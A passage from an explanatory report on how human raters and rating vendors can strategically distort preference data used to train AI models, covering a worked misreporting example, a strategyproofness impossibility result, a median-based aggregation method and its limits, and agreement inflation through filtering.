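If both raters report honestly, the method chooses A and each rater gets a value of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the method chooses B. The first rater's value rises to 0.75, the second's falls to 0, and the total falls from 1 to 0.75. Subtracting an offset from the first rater's scores would not expose this, because they faked an opinion about something they don't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

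A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

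Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights on the features separately, takes the median across raters for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. The most a rater can gain by lying falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons they make. This guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently. If more detail always meant less warmth, a rater might again gain by lying about one to influence the other. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison.

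Even when every rater is honest, a median can hide a minority's serious objection. If three raters give a feature a weight of +1 and two give it −10, the median is +1 and the average is −3.4. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel, so the two raters' serious objection has no more effect than a mild one.

The paper contains no experiments, and its worst cases may be rare in paid work. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training, and one rater among thousands has little influence. The risk seems greater in open feedback systems, where organised groups can take part and know which model they are influencing.

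Companies that sell ratings can also have a stake in the scores. If a developer judges them by how well their raters agree, they gain by coaching raters towards one answer or removing dissenting scores before delivery. This report has no direct evidence of how often this happens, but filtering alone can raise agreement a great deal, as it did when Wang and colleagues openly filtered HelpSteer2-Preference. A developer can protect itself by requiring every original judgement, with rater identifiers, and calculating agreement from those.
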